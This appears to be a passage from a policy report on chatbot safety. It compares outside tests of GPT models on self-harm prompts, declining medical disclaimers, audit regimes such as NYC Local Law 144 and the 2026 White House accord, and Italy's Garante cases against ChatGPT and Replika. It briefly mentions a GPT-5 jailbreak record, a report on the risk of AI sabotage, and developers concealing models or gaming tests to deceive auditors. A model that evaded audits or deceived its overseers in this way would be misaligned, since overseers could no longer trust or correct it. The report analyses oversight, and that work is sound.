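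In a later comparison by the group, GPT-5 gave harmful replies in 63 of 120 cases and the older GPT-4o in 52, Futurism reports. If the replies were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The group nevertheless presented GPT-5 as a step backwards and urged EU regulators to intervene, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

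Stamatis and colleagues also used the group's prompts but got much lower figures for GPT-5, with harmful replies in 12% of cases on self-harm, 18% on eating disorders and 31% on drugs. The rates for GPT-5.1 were 44%, 58% and 54%, and GPT-5.2 fell in between on all three topics. The gap between the two teams' figures for GPT-5 is so large that differences in how they ran or scored the tests must explain part of it.

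Both teams have a stake in the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its work includes public campaigns and policy advocacy. *Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that did better than OpenAI's models in the same tests. Common Sense Media, which has also tested chatbots with teenage accounts, sponsored one of California's bills on the subject. These interests may influence which prompts a group chooses and what it calls harmful, but they don't make the transcripts false.

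OpenAI's own measurement is more favourable. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update on 3 October 2025 cut replies that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80% compared with the August version. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, and language models graded the safety tests it published with the update, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test of the same two versions would be.

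### The decline in medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models' answers include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor. They asked each model 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, repeating each question three times through the model's API. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

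The years are when the models were released. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025. The mix of models also changed from year to year. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, while the 2025 average covers models from four companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the 2024 average. Assuming that average weights its nine models equally, the other eight included disclaimers in a little over 1% of answers.

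Comparing each company with itself removes most of this problem.

| Company | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% | GPT-4.5, 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta, 6% | Grok 3, 0% |

The decline is therefore real for this kind of question. It is less certain for medical images. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but their separate figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash range from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

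The study counted a response as having a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, for example by saying that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues rated the urgency of 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms, and put the questions to four models in July 2025. The models advised seeing a professional in 97% of the 908 answers, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. The advice became firmer as the cases became more urgent. In the 40 most urgent cases, 156 of 160 answers plainly told the patient to see a doctor, often urgently.

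The two studies are compatible. Chatbots have largely stopped saying "I am not a doctor", but they still usually tell people with worrying symptoms to see one. For most patients, being told to see a doctor is probably more useful than the disclaimer because it gives them something to do, though it doesn't help them judge whether the rest of the answer is right. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was accurate.

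Other studies confirm that the rate of disclaimers varies widely with the task and the prompt. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about back pain but only 28% of answers that involved images. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, GPT-4o included a caution in 1.3% of answers with one style of prompt and around 70% with another. Disclaimers may also be no more common where answers are more dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek's answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

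Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for customers may want users to trust their products more. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may also have thought disclaimers were less necessary. The loss may matter less than it seems, because general disclaimers did little to change behaviour in most experiments.

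### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Incident databases record actual events, but their totals also rise when use or reporting grows, as does Charlotin's count of court decisions involving invented material. If chatbots cause one serious incident per million conversations and newspapers report a tenth of such incidents, a billion conversations would produce 1,000 incidents and 100 reports. If use then triples, the risk per conversation halves and newspapers report a fifth of incidents, there would be 1,500 incidents and 300 reports, so the database total would triple even though each conversation carried half the risk.

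Charlotin's count roughly tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Researchers can't turn this count into a rate because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepared with chatbots. Some databases also mix demonstrations with injuries. For example, OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) records an experiment by security researchers.

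A random sample of real conversations would be better, because researchers could use it to estimate how often harms occur. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and an automatic safety filter had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In three of those 80, all involving self-harm, Ash had not offered crisis resources.

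Three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of those flagged and 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the filter missed. All three percentages are correct, and a company could report whichever suits it. The number of failures may be higher than three, because clinicians saw only conversations that the language model had flagged.

All three failures came from the September 2025 half of the sample and none from the December half. This is not good evidence of improvement, because the researchers had tightened the rule for flagging conversations, so clinicians reviewed only 68 in December compared with 276 in September. Outsiders can't check such results without help from the company, which holds the conversations.

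### Which of the four tools can take credit

None of the changes can be confidently attributed to fines, risk management frameworks, red teaming or audits. Fines under the EU AI Act are the easiest to rule out for general-purpose models, because the Commission could not impose them until August 2026, after nearly all of these tests. Frameworks and voluntary promises did not stop medical disclaimers from disappearing. Most leading developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish their models' limitations, yet their later models' answers to patients included those limitations less often.

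Red teaming has a somewhat stronger claim to have reduced harms. OpenAI's October 2025 update followed the usual cycle of testing and repair, but OpenAI made it under several pressures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had published its test in August, and on 26 August the first RAND study appeared and Adam Raine's parents sued the company. OpenAI might have made the update even if any one of these had not happened.

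The difference between apps and APIs is the best evidence that safeguards work, since the RAND team tested both in the same week. It doesn't show why the companies added the safeguards. California's requirement for a suicide protocol took effect between the two RAND studies, but the first study did not test the public apps, so it provides no earlier figure for them.

Researchers could better measure the effects of the laws that start in 2027. New York's restrictions on chatbots for minors take effect on 1 January, six months before most of California's new duties. If researchers ran the same prompts from teenage accounts in both states and in a third state before and after each date, they could see whether replies changed first in the state where the law had changed. Cantor and colleagues also suggest that companies give researchers a stable way to test their public chatbots, which would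 help separate the effect of a law from that of a routine update. The comparison between states would fail if a company applied New York's rules nationwide at once.

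## Audit records: what happened where audits were required or promised

Repeated tests can show that a chatbot has become safer or riskier, but they can't show outsiders why it changed or who at the company knew. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out. Few audits of this kind have examined chatbots, so the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software. Researchers found that most of the employers they checked had posted no audit, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those employers were breaking the law.

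### Three layers of audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines how a model's developer organises its work. A model audit tests the model before anyone builds a product on it. An application audit examines the finished product and continues after release.

Suppose a company builds a companion app on a model it rents from a developer. The chatbot offers a crisis line in short conversations but stops doing so in very long ones, both because the model follows its safety training less reliably as a conversation grows and because the company has added a hidden instruction never to break character.

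Governance auditors would read the developer's procedures, reconstruct its design decisions and tests, and work out who is responsible for what. They could find that the developer never tests conversations longer than 20 messages and that nobody has the job of telling customers so. They probably wouldn't find that the crisis line disappears from the chatbot's replies, because they examine only the organisation.

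Model auditors could find the weakness if they ran long enough conversations, but many standard tests use single questions. Mökander and colleagues suggest that model audits cover at least performance, resistance to unexpected prompts, protection of training data and truthfulness. A model could do well on all four and still stop supporting a suicidal user after 200 messages. Model auditors also wouldn't know about the hidden instruction, since the app's maker adds it later.

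Application auditors have the best chance of catching the fault because they test the product that people use, with both causes present. They might not be able to tell which cause matters more, and their finding would help users of other apps built on the same model only if it reached the developer. For this reason, Mökander and colleagues want the results of each audit to be used in the others. If model auditors reported the 20-message limit, for instance, application auditors would know to try longer conversations.

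Their scheme applies governance audits only to the developers of models, because auditing the many scattered businesses that build products on those models would be impractical. This leaves a gap for companion chatbots. In the example, nobody would examine how the app's maker came to approve its instruction. California's SB 1119 partly fills this gap by making the operator of a companion chatbot responsible for the audit. The scheme also leaves open who should carry out audits and how to make companies act on them, and the experience in New York suggests that an audit law's success depends on how it handles both.

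### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor without special access can only type questions and read the answers, as a user does. Specialists call this black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators of the leading models had only this access at the end of 2025.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors miss too much when they can only question a model from outside. An auditor with access to a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively, investigate what causes a bad reply, and retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the safeguards. Documents describing the company's training methods and its own test results also help auditors look for faults where they are likely to be.

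In the companion example, an auditor who could only prompt the chatbot might spend weeks on conversations too short to reveal the fault, while one who could read the company's log of user complaints might find it in an afternoon. Auditors can also learn from internal records whether a manager knew about the fault and released the chatbot anyway, which they can't learn by prompting it.

Companies reasonably object that deep access is dangerous. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the company's safeguards. Conversation logs contain users' secrets. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls restrict some material, and that an auditor who works for several developers might pass information between them.

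Other industries routinely protect confidential information during reviews. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the confidential records in a closed environment and report only its conclusions. AI auditors could likewise work on a developer's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator examine a model while protecting each side's information, though so far only on small systems that the public doesn't use. A closed environment can also prevent the company from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them.

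The security objection is strongest for model weights and much weaker for test results, release decisions and complaint logs with names removed. These records may well be more useful than weights for auditing everyday chatbot harms. A company that refuses to show an auditor the minutes of a release meeting is protecting itself more from embarrassment or lawsuits than from theft.

### New York City's law on hiring software

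New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain software to score or rank job applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on a website and tell candidates that they use the software.

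The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.6, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

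About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked what employers had done, in *Null Compliance*. They trained 155 students to search as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its pages on two job sites. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

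These figures don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, weights the score above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software can therefore require an audit at one employer and not at another. Employers can also send the notice by email, which the students wouldn't have seen.

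Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They can count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and outsiders can't challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't cover them.

The reports that employers did post looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may simply have stopped using the software.

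Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 employers audit their software and 40 get a bad result. If 20 of the other 60 publish their reports and only one of the 40 does, the public sees 21 reports, 95% of them favourable, although only 60% of the audits were. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a bad ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawyer may reasonably advise that not publishing is the smaller risk.

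The penalty did little to change that advice. A violation costs between $500 and $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 over a year. When the study appeared, the city agency responsible for enforcement relied on complaints and had no power to start investigations on its own. The researchers knew of no complaints, which is unsurprising because job seekers can't see what software an employer uses or how much weight the employer gives it.

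New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed the agency's work. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the agency had found one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same group. If all 17 were real violations, the agency caught about 6% of them. Even if every violation it caught led to the maximum fine for a full year, the expected penalty per violation would be only about $32,000. The agency has since promised to enforce the law more actively. DLA Piper is telling employers that their risk has increased, so the review may improve compliance more than the law's first two years did.

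More reports have appeared over time, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 that were public by early November 2024. Critics, including some who have carried out these audits, say the audits do not fully evaluate the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave many choices to the auditor, including how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

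Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to know which employers use the software and how it treated applicants before and after the audits, but the law doesn't provide either piece of information.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union's yearly audits of very large platforms, a company can't quietly decide that it is exempt, as it can in New York, because the European Commission publicly designates each service. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act also has stricter rules on independence. An audit firm may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The firm's fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

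The quality of these audits is harder to judge, largely because the criteria are so general. The Act requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against risk. When auditors examine ChatGPT, they will be able to confirm that OpenAI assessed the risk to children's well-being and did something about it, but two careful auditors could disagree about whether it did enough. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) makes the broader complaint that American and European laws often leave it unclear what auditing an AI system means.

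An auditor might check only what is easy to check, such as whether a document exists and is signed. Mökander and colleagues doubt that any audit limited to compliance can provide enough assurance about a language model, and they want auditors to also ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. New York has the opposite problem, because its auditors calculate an exact number that covers only a small part of what matters.

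### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot companies will probably be as reluctant to publish bad audit results as New York employers are. An audit showing that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in long conversations would be valuable evidence in a bereaved family's lawsuit, just as a low impact ratio is in a rejected job applicant's. SB 1119 limits this problem by requiring operators to send the Attorney General a summary, so a company that files nothing is more likely to be noticed than a New York employer that posts nothing.

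Most New York employers lease their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually get to see the vendor's model or training data. The auditor of a companion app built on a rented model is in the same position, and can test the app thoroughly without being able to find out why it fails.

Companies will probably have less freedom to decide whether a chatbot law covers them, because a regulator can open an account and talk to a chatbot, whereas only the employer knows how much weight its managers give to a score. Companies and regulators could still disagree about some cases, such as whether a general assistant that many people treat as a friend is a companion chatbot.

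The impact ratio used in hiring audits doesn't transfer well to chatbots. Every job applicant is either selected or not, so an auditor can compare groups using complete records. A chatbot company has no comparable record of who was harmed. A user who follows bad medical advice may never report it, and a reply that comforts one person may deepen another's dependence. Auditors of chatbots will need several measures, including simulated crises, samples of real conversations and checks on whether problems were fixed. Because these auditors have more to decide, it matters more who selects them.

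### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which appears as SpaceX in later statements) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds get fixed. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

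This structure is sensible and close to the one large companies use for their accounts. It also covers internal audit, which SaferAI rates as weak at most developers. But the dangers the accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Mascellino mentions no commitment on self-harm, emotional dependence or false information. An auditor could therefore approve everything the accord lists without checking how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers.

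On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by that day how they will introduce their technical controls. They have promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

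Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor needs as criteria. If each company writes its own standards, it will also decide what its auditor checks. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait years for a report.

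Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Assessments could therefore vary widely in quality, and a developer could keep its promise by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, or by agreeing on a scope so narrow that a good result means little. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if customers or governments insisted on accreditation. Her criticism is still fair, because the published commitments settle none of these points.

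The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. The companies' record on their 2023 White House promises somewhat supports his view, since the average signatory could document only about half of what researchers looked for. The new accord is at least easier to check, because the test is whether a company has an auditor on 31 December.

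### Graded levels of assurance

An "audit" can be three weeks of questions or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The table lists their descriptions of the levels and their very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them |
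|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
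| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors of the companion app would largely take the company's word. They might, for example, accept its staff's statement that they had tested long conversations. At level 2, the auditors would repeat some of those tests, interview staff and confirm that the model they examined is the one people use. The last check matters because the app and its underlying model can behave very differently, as the RAND team's tests on suicide showed. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, which address companies that try to deceive their auditors.

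Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. The accord does not specify a level, so a three-week audit would appear to satisfy it as well as a three-year one.

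They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might submit its safest model while running a riskier version elsewhere, or change a filter or hidden instruction the week after the auditors leave. An audit report should therefore state the conditions on which its conclusions depend and lapse when those conditions change. New York's yearly audits and California's audits every two years are too infrequent for chatbots that companies update every few weeks, though California does require a new audit before some riskier changes.

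The proposal covers everyday harm better than most. One of its four risk areas includes emotional dependence, psychosis linked to AI and facilitation of self-harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit that area, according to the same paper. It gives less attention to minor false information. When Brundage and colleagues compared their list with 300 recent incidents, they set aside cases without very significant harm, such as invented references in a machine learning textbook.

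Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their cost estimates still help in judging exemptions. California exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million until 2032. For a company just below that line, a level 1 audit would cost only around 0.1% of revenue. For a startup with revenue of $5 million, it would cost between 6% and 12%, though a simpler audit of one small app might be much cheaper. These figures suggest that California could have set the line far lower.

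### Who pays and who checks the auditors

The audited company pays the auditor in nearly all these arrangements. Financial auditing has long had this conflict of interest and has sometimes failed badly. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI auditing because there are so few leading developers. An audit firm that specialised in the accord's six signatories would lose a sixth of its possible customers if it offended one of them.

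AI Audits USA reports that three firms produced more than half of the published hiring audits in New York. If one of those firms uses a weak method, many employers' audits will have the same weakness, though this concentration doesn't necessarily mean that the work is poor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period when people move between developers and audit firms. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. For example, developers could pay a levy into a fund that assigns the auditors. Developers could then no longer dismiss an auditor who reports bad news, but somebody would have to supervise the fund.

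They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. A nonprofit body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would supervise these organisations. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's planned registry of AI auditors is a step in this direction, but the accord has no equivalent.

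### Whether users see a usable result

Auditors usually write for directors and regulators. Mökander and colleagues expect most governance reports to stay private, with selected findings going to law enforcers and to businesses that build on the model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, but developers can currently influence whether an assessment is published, which makes it hard to know what the unpublished ones contained.

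New York did require employers to publish audit reports for ordinary people, but the reports were hard to find and use. The students often failed to find anything in half an hour, even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some reports were in website footers, and others were among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted an audit along with a long explanation of why it didn't need one. None of the reports explained the numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the reports.

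A chatbot audit could easily end the same way, because SB 1119 requires only a high-level summary on the operator's website. A statement that an independent auditor reviewed the company's child safety measures might even do harm if parents took it as a guarantee. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, when the auditor has promised much less.

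A parent would learn more from a plain result, such as "In 1,000 simulated crises lasting up to 300 messages, this version failed to offer help in 12." The parent would also need the figure for competing products, which requires auditors to run the same tests on all of them. Most evaluators of leading models work under separate, confidential contracts and choose their own methods, so even honest reports may not be comparable. Until regulators or auditors agree on common tests, the results will mainly be useful to readers who can ask the auditor questions, such as insurers, school districts and businesses deciding which model to buy.

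## Enforcement records: what fines and orders changed

Regulators can act against a chatbot without waiting for an auditor. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after seeing news reports and making its own checks. The makers of both chatbots changed their products within months, and the Garante fined them about two years after the blocks. A court has since annulled the larger fine, against OpenAI, and Replika's maker has challenged the other.

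### The ban on ChatGPT

The leak of ChatGPT users' data on 20 March 2023 may have affected 440 people in Italy. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of it from the press and began examining the whole service. Ten days after the leak, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in practice banned ChatGPT there.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the regulator's reasons, which went well beyond the leak and were based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data to train its models and had no legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent, for doing so. ChatGPT also made false statements about people, and OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did not check users' ages.

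On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met those seven. It had published a notice about training, created a form for objecting to the use of personal data or asking for its deletion, and let users keep their conversations out of training. It also asked new users for their date of birth, turned away those under 13 and asked older minors to confirm that a parent had agreed.

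These changes were real but modest. A child could still enter a false date of birth. OpenAI had found no reliable way to correct a false statement about a person and said it was still researching one.

### A fine for failing to inform the public

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it in December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover. The GDPR allowed a fine of up to 4%, or roughly €38 million.

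| Breach | Share of the fine |
|---|---|
| No identified legal basis for training, poor information for the public, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023 | €5,680,000 |

More than a third of the fine was a penalty for poor risk communication. One of the Garante's nine conditions required OpenAI to run a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May 2023, and to agree the content with the regulator in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two newspapers, put up a web page and proposed an educational video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, but the regulator replied that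 the plans were unlikely to reach enough people. The Garante later rejected OpenAI's explanation that it was a small organisation with little time.

Along with the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign in the same media, with content approved by the Garante. OpenAI would have had to explain how ChatGPT works, how it collects data from users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data deleted.

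A public campaign made sense for this risk because people who had never opened ChatGPT could have personal information in its training data, and a notice inside the product would not reach them. People would also have learned from the campaign what they could do, which the experiments on warnings suggest is important. But the campaign concerned privacy, so it would not necessarily have covered other risks, such as a lawyer relying on invented court decisions or a lonely user becoming emotionally dependent. The order required OpenAI to report on the campaign afterwards but set no target for how many people should understand the message or act on it.

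The campaign never took place. Italian law suspended the order automatically when OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

On 21 March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine as well, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), is based entirely on which country's regulator had the right to decide the case.

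Every EU country has its own data protection authority. When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule normally has one authority lead the case and cooperate with the others. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. A company with no EU establishment can't use the rule, so each national authority can act against it.

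OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had begun its penalty proceedings three weeks before that recognition and reached its decision nearly nine months after it.

The Garante had tried to respect the rule by dividing the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before February 2024 and sent the continuing ones, including ChatGPT's false statements about people, to Ireland. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up in an EU country while a case is pending, the case passes to that country's authority.

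The board had written that the question "mainly" concerned continuing breaches. The Garante took this to mean that finished breaches stayed with the original authority, but the court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also thought the Garante's approach would create a practical problem, because courts would have to examine the details of each breach before they knew whether the regulator could act.

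OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court upheld this one without considering the other nine. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether €15 million was too much. Each side had to pay its own legal costs, partly because the question was new.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) describes the ruling as a transfer of the case to the Irish regulator, which will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. In their view, the Irish regulator's authority comes from the company's Irish establishment, and some of the conduct ended before that establishment existed. If they are right, no regulator can now punish that conduct.

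The leak is the clearest example of this problem. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, so the deadline passed before the Irish subsidiary was founded. Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question. Until it does, a foreign company facing fines in several countries has a reason to set up in a country of its choice before any of those countries reaches a decision. Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI chose Ireland for this purpose, and ordinary commercial reasons could explain the move.

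According to PPC Land, the Garante could still take the case to Italy's Court of Cassation as of June 2026. There appears to be no public record that it has since done so.

### What the ban and the fine each achieved

The ban produced changes in about four weeks. The Garante wrote that the breaches ended only because of its emergency order. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly, since it could not serve its 1.8 million monthly users in Italy until it satisfied the regulator. It also had a list of what it needed to do.

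Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. OpenAI probably would not have made them as soon without an order, but it might have made some of them later, because it had already drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks in February 2023, before the ban.

The fine came 19 months after the ban. Most of it was for conduct between November 2022 and March 2023, and the rest was for the inadequate information campaign of May 2023. OpenAI had already made most of the changes the regulator wanted, and nothing in the decision or judgment indicates that it changed ChatGPT again because of the fine. The €15 million was equivalent to less than six days of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The company had to pay lawyers and provide the guarantee, but it never paid the fine itself.

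Other regulators have obtained changes without fines. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later, after improving its notices and making it easier to object. X also agreed to stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok after the Irish authority took it to court. These cases show that regulators can influence companies' decisions about training data, but not that they can make a chatbot safer to talk to.

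### Replika and Character.AI

The Replika case involves harms closer to those that worry legislators most. Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka said the service was for adults, but according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and the chatbot did not block people who said they were children. Some of the chatbot's replies were sexually explicit.

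The Garante blocked Replika in Italy on 2 February 2023 and set conditions for its return that June. Luka added an age check to every registration page and a 24-hour "cooling-off period" to stop children who had been turned away from trying again with another date of birth. It also promised to detect minors from what they wrote and to stop sexual conversations in Italy.

Two years later the Garante tested the product and found that the new age check was easy to avoid. A child could get around the cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address. Someone who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep the account. The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18. Luka had also added a button for reporting inappropriate replies, but the regulator couldn't find out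 what happened to the reports.

The Garante announced a €5 million fine in May 2025 and ordered Luka to fix these faults within 30 days. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka has challenged the decision, according to Garante Privacy's *AI*, the press release on the case. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If that was true and Luka has raised the point in court, the ruling on ChatGPT could help the company.

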